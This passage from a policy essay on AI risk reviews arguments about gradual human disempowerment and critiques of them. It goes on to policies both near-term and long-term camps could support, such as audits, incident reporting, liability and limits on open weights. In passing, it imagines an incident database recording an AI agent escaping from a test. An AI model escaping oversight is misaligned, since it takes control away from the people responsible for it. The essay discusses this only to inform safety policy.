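- **The economy:** Companies have to attract workers and customers. If AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions, people have less to bargain with.
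- **Culture:** People have always produced the stories and ideas that other people live by. AI could come to produce most of them, including material that exploits psychological weaknesses.
- **The state:** Governments rely on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. One that could get its revenue from AI companies and its administration from software would have less reason to listen to voters.

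A change in one area can speed up change in others. A company that no longer needs workers has more money to influence politicians, who may then do less to protect workers. Each step could be legal and even popular, since the software might do the work better and more cheaply than the people it replaced.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop the harm even if they noticed it, because the tools for doing so, such as voting and consumer choice, would be weakening at the same time. Competition would also discourage anyone from holding back alone.

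Jedlička finds the accounts by Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team too passive. He argues that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

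Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does mention citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account governments respond with more surveillance, so resistance only increases the danger. Jedlička is right that resistance could also succeed.

Jedlička's historical examples only partly support his argument. The Luddites clearly noticed what was happening to them, but he concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. The writers could strike because the studios needed scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this leverage shrinks as AI gets better at the work, so people who wait until the harm is obvious may have little left to bargain with. The disagreement is largely about timing and whether resistance grows faster than dependence. The alternative Jedlička expects is serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people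 who have lost out to it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects on different grounds. It argues that if people keep much more money than AI systems do, they will still decide what to pay for, even if AI supplies most of the culture. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose influence to those who choose more wisely. The essay expects power to become concentrated among a few people, but does not expect all humans to lose it.

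But legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British ministers govern in the King's name, but he decides very little. Wealthy people who relied on AI for all their advice could end up in a similar position. Even if the essay is right, most people in later generations would be born without a share of the wealth or much say in how others used it. The essay is therefore a better reply to fears about humanity as a whole than to fears about generational harm.

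*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots and explains how it could spread to society. If people working with AI produced work faster or more cheaply, they could outcompete people working alone, even if their work reflected human values less well. More of the economy and culture would then depend on such work. Each step in this argument is conditional, and evidence of disempowerment in conversations today doesn't show that the later steps will happen.

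### Policies that both sides could support

If present harms can grow into lasting ones, people working on discrimination and people working on extinction face some of the same problems. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability research, which first addressed social risks. Researchers now use related methods to study existential risks.

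In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that the two AI camps could cooperate on selected policies and keep their separate views. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision without having to agree on the reasons for it. For example, one councillor might vote for a cycle lane to reduce pollution and another to reduce traffic.

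The RAND panel gives a small example of how this might work. The moderator asked for policies that people could accept whatever they thought about existential risk. Nidhi Kalra, who did not think AI posed an existential risk, suggested not integrating it into critical infrastructure too quickly. Benjamin Boudreaux, who thought it did, suggested letting outsiders audit technology companies' claims. Both proposals make sense under either view, but neither panellist was asked to accept the other's. Policies are also easier to support before anyone has worked out the details.

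Incident reporting can serve both camps if the rules cover more than disasters. One public database could record both a program that wrongly cut off benefits and an AI agent that escaped from a test. If companies had to report only incidents with many deaths, the database would miss the small failures that matter most to the accumulative hypothesis. Even a broad rule would miss the gradual loss of a skill, which produces no incident to report.

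Audits are probably the best common ground, because auditors need access to a company's models and records whichever danger they are investigating. The camps could still disagree about what to examine first. A team that spends its whole budget testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons won't find out whether a lending program is unfair. For slow harms, the timing of an audit matters as much as its subject. A single inspection of the school software described above might find that its predictions are accurate, while inspections every five years could show that the district kept losing teachers.

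People focused on present-day harm and people focused on long-term risk could both support liability, but agreement would be easier in principle than in practice because the first group would gain far more from it. Someone refused a loan because of a faulty program can sue, and the threat of a lawsuit may make the lender more careful. That threat is much weaker for catastrophes, because courts can collect only a limited amount, and for slow harms, because victims can struggle to prove their case.

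Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies watch particular sectors for harms that build up and share their findings, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced models, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. This would avoid using one procedure for every danger, although the sector bodies would still need to know what level of accumulated damage should trigger action.

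The two aims conflict more directly over open model weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, study and change the model. Researchers can then look for bias without the company's permission, and smaller countries and firms depend less on a few suppliers. But people can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Jeff Alstott, another RAND panellist, worried that AI would supply the technical knowledge needed to bring back smallpox. Publishing the weights of a model that could do that might be an irreversible mistake.

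Later generations have an interest on both sides, since they could suffer from either a released weapon or a permanent monopoly. A developer could give approved researchers access without publishing the weights. This would help them search for bias, but it would do little for anyone who mainly objected to a company deciding who got approved. The camps disagree less about weaker models, where publication adds little danger, so they might agree on a test of dangerous capabilities even if they disagreed about where to set the limit.

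People can also agree on a pause in AI development without agreeing on what it should achieve. Someone who fears superintelligence might sign a petition for a pause to allow more safety research, while someone concerned about energy or jobs might sign it to slow the spread of AI. But a pause on training more powerful models would leave existing ones in use, so a school authority could go on using one that directs teachers away from poor districts.

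The supporters would also disagree about when to end it. Proof that the next model was controllable might satisfy the first but not the second. Kalra's suggestion of slower adoption in critical infrastructure avoids part of this problem because it applies to today's systems as well as later ones. An electricity company could keep its manual controls and the staff who know how to use them until it had shown that it could run without the software. This condition makes sense whether the feared cause of failure is a bug, a cyberattack or a superintelligence.
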